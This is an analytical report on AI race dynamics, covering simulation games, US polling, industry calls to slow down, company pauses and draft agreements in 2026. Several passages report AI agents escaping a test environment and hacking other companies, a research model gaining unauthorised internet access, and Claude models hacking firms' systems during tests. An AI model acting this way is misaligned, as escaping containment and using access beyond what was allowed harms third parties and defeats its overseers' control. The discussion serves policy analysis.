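Disposition would be the main influence on unsafe choices if competitive people made them 70% of the time and pro-social people 40%, whether they were ahead or behind. Race position would be the main influence if both groups made them 45% of the time when ahead and 65% when behind. Another possibility is that only competitive people become reckless when they fall behind, in which case either choosing less competitive leaders or preventing large gaps between rivals would reduce the danger.

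Researchers should repeat the experiment with teams of executives and officials, for much larger prizes, because a group may behave differently from its members. Simulation games already put such people in more realistic roles, but they rarely assign positions at random. If the same teams stayed careful or reckless from race to race, whatever position they drew, that would be good evidence that organisations have lasting dispositions, as individuals do.

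## Would the people in charge cooperate?

The strangers in the race experiment could not talk to each other. In simulation games, people who know the field play executives and heads of government who can negotiate, cheat, sign treaties and start wars.

### Playing at an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the years before advanced AI arrives. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play two governments and two technology companies, for example the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn has three steps:

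1. Every team picks two policy actions, which can be anything from a new visa for researchers to a cyberattack. It also divides its research effort between projects, including safety research.
2. The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and can keep them secret afterwards.
3. The facilitator works out what happens and moves the world on by two years.

If teams agree to slow down, the facilitator may ask each one in private whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. A team that reaches the most advanced AI can deploy it, and a dice roll then determines whether the system is safe.

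Companies almost always raced when research was public, and in most games governments backed their own companies. Deception was also common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a team playing Microsoft that signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated. This could happen even if most players were trustworthy. If each of four teams has an 80% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

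No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players worried about AI safety in real life, and nearly every game had at least one team that championed it. Some players did pause before anyone reached AGI, when restraint seems to have been easier because no one had a finished system to give up. Those games often ended better.

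More than one team often reached advanced AI on the final turn. Each team rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the one that was ahead, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. The facilitators came to think that rival states often need a treaty guaranteeing each state's independence, whichever one wins. Such a treaty would reduce hostility if the losers expected the winner to keep it.

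Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and signed treaties with strong verification. Even then, the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

### How far to believe the game

The facilitators decide what follows from each action, so their beliefs affect the results. If they think cooperation makes AI safer, cooperative teams will tend to get better endings. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

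The rules also encourage racing. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and the designers set up the game so that companies would race unless governments acted. Players who know that a session is about to end can cheat on the last turn without fear of retaliation. Real companies rarely know that a decision is their last, although a developer close to superintelligence might believe so.

Most players were young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and many came from circles interested in AI risk. Someone playing a chief executive is supposed to do what they think a real one would do, so even a careful person might deploy an unsafe system in the game. This could explain why the players refused to delay, which is surprising from a group you might expect to be unusually careful. The games are therefore better evidence of what informed people expect from leaders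 than of what leaders are like.

The players, who were mostly Western, portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and AI companies as more reckless than either. They also tended to have new Republican presidents abandon their Democratic predecessors' agreements. If that is realistic, an agreement depends on the dispositions of future leaders as well as those of the leaders who sign it.

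### Voters who want to lead and to slow down

Voters could push their governments towards racing or restraint, and surveys seem to show that Americans want both. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all.

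The research organisation RAND seems to have found more enthusiasm than Pew did. In its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Much of the difference probably comes from the scales, since Pew's total rises to 77% if we count "somewhat important" answers as support.

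Questions like these don't present leading as a trade-off. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), interviewers asked only how important, if at all, leadership was. Change Research, a polling company, did present a trade-off when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. But in the company's March 2025 survey, a majority had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

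These answers are compatible, because a person can value American leadership and still value safety more. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. If 65% think so and 77% think leadership is at least somewhat important, the two groups add up to 142%, so at least 42% of people must belong to both.

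"Stricter rules" is vague, however. Some voters may picture labels on AI-generated videos or limits on chatbots for children. They might not support a rule that stopped American companies from training more capable models.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that found more support for guardrails on AI than for the view that America should lead China in technology. This is weaker evidence, because the popularity of two separate ideas doesn't show which one people would give up for the other. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents artists whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned the poll.

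RAND's survey also found that people who knew more about AI thought it more important for America to lead, but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND concludes that this worry comes from broader attitudes to China. If the worry reflects zero-sum thinking, which people seem to acquire early in life, better news about AI safety would do little to reduce it.

An older experiment tested whether a short message could make people see a conflict between racing and cooperating. In a survey published in 2019, GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short news article, and all rated their agreement with two policies: investing more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and cooperating with China even if America lost some of its advantages. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, people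 on average weakly agreed with both, and their views on the two policies were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

An article that quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with military investment by 27% and made people more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. An article that quoted Stephen Hawking, with a similar warning and an appeal to common humanity, had little effect, as did one that urged America to stay ahead. Because the two warnings were similar, the difference in their effects may be due to the speaker or to chance.

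Public opinion seems to give leaders a lot of freedom on AI policy. An American president could probably find majority support for either beating China or slowing AI, depending on how he or she presented the choice. But distrust could make it harder to win support for a slowdown. In Pew's February survey, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly.

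The Trump administration has mostly presented the choice as a race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a prediction that inspectors could in principle prove wrong. But someone who really thought nothing else mattered would have an enmity close to 1 and accept almost any risk to avoid losing. We can't tell from a short public remark which of these beliefs is behind the policy.

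Some American politicians outside the administration are more worried about the technology itself. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers called recent misconduct by AI agents a warning shot.

### How much an act reveals

An act is evidence of willingness to hold back only if an unwilling company would be less likely to do it.

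Suppose we are 30% confident that a company would hold back if its rivals did. The table uses invented numbers to show how confident we should be after seeing what the company does.

| What the company does | Chance if it is willing | Chance if it is unwilling | Our confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a public statement | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Refuses to sign it | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Pauses after a security breach | 40% | 30% | 36% |
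| Pauses for months with nothing of its own to fix | 20% | 2% | 81% |

A company's easy gesture is weak evidence that it is willing to cooperate, but refusing to make one is stronger evidence that it is unwilling. Even an expensive pause is weak evidence of willingness if an unwilling company would have had to pause too.

### Calls to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

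In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes the letter, whose signers wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Signing may have felt risky to some employees. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous in a copy of the list made on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

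People in an assurance game would sign such a statement, but so might people in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would prefer an agreement enforced on everyone. The signatures therefore show that many employees dislike the race, but not what their companies would do if a rival stopped.

The employees' views also differed from what some of their leaders were promoting. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that same day for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available. He presented this as protection against a future that a few companies and governments control.

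On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He had previously called a substantial slowdown untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) describes his plan, which has three steps:

- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of its own employees.
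- The companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei said he was not calling for a halt to training, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the plan, according to Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*.

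Admitting evaluators could shorten the time a company can cheat undetected, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggested it, though it doesn't slow anything by itself. It is also a better signal of a company's intentions than a statement, because a company that planned to cheat would have a reason to keep evaluators out.

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI has paused some of its most advanced work twice. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had stopped AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said a significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused afterwards until they met stricter security rules. The company moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering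 projects so that engineers could work on security.

Anthropic did not follow, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its safeguards already prevent the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to get ahead of its competitors would have given the same reason.

The second pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company says the pause had a "real competitive cost".

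These pauses are better evidence than the statements, since OpenAI gave up time while its rivals kept working. But a purely self-interested company might also have stopped after its software attacked other businesses, because another attack could bring lawsuits and tougher laws. OpenAI stopped to repair its own security, which shows some care about accidents but doesn't show that it is willing to wait for a rival.

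Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. It also had its own problems to fix. Anderson Morris notes that Claude models had hacked three companies' systems during tests in July.

A six-week delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at the new speed would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old one. Delaying only pretraining would probably slow progress less than that.

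METR was already studying Anthropic when Amodei made his September call, so METR's finding doesn't show that the company ignored his advice. Anthropic also chose to let METR see internal data and interview staff shortly before selling shares to the public. That took some openness, although the company removed a lot from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what caused the acceleration would have helped competitors speed up too.

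In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the danger depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do. He also thinks good practices can spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

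Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while it sets this example, and that its racing encourages others to race. He adds that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk small, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. The recruiting story is a real example of competition rewarding caution, if Amodei describes it accurately. But this probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, because many recruits might lose interest in a company that had fallen a year behind by being careful.

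### Attempts at an agreement

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the broadest agreement of 2026, committed its signatories to little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

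The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By the reasoning in the table, their absence is more informative than the signatures, because they would have given up little by signing. But it doesn't prove that they would refuse to hold back, since a government might dislike the forum or the wording, or prefer to negotiate directly with its main rival. Many Google DeepMind and Meta employees signed the July statement, so a company's refusal may be weak evidence of what its employees think.

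On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a more demanding proposal, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. The statement didn't oblige OpenAI to stop anything, but the company did decide to publish figures it considers commercially sensitive, on a measure called perplexity.

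Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity.

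Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model more powerful through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks instead of accurate prediction. Kaplan expects such a limit would push companies to do more of this.

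The exchange is mildly encouraging, because two close rivals each gave up some secrecy and discussed the details of a common rule. But they still lack a measure that both accept, so neither could tell whether the other was keeping to a limit. Companies that did not want a limit could also argue about measurement for years.

### An act that would count

Game designers could more clearly separate the effects of leaders' dispositions from the effects of the rules. They could randomly assign each team either a leader who wants to win no matter what or one who fears disaster, and independently decide which games have inspectors. Judges who did not know the leaders' instructions would decide the outcomes. If fearful leaders kept agreements much more often than ambitious ones even with inspectors present, that would be evidence that verification can't replace a willingness to cooperate.

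Real companies could soon provide a better test. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Once evaluators work inside several companies, they may be able to confirm that a rival has slowed down. Everyone could then see whether OpenAI slowed down too.

The most convincing act would be for a leading company to postpone a training run it was ready to start, when it had no security breach of its own to repair. The company would say publicly what its rivals had to do for the delay to continue, and let evaluators confirm that it was keeping its word. The delay would also have to be long enough to hurt the company, perhaps six months instead of six weeks. It would be even more convincing if the company kept waiting after a competitor outside the arrangement released a better model.

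A government could do something similar by letting a rival's inspectors into its largest data centres, or by forbidding one of its companies to train a model that foreigners might soon match. Officials who say a rival will never pause could also name the evidence that would change their minds.
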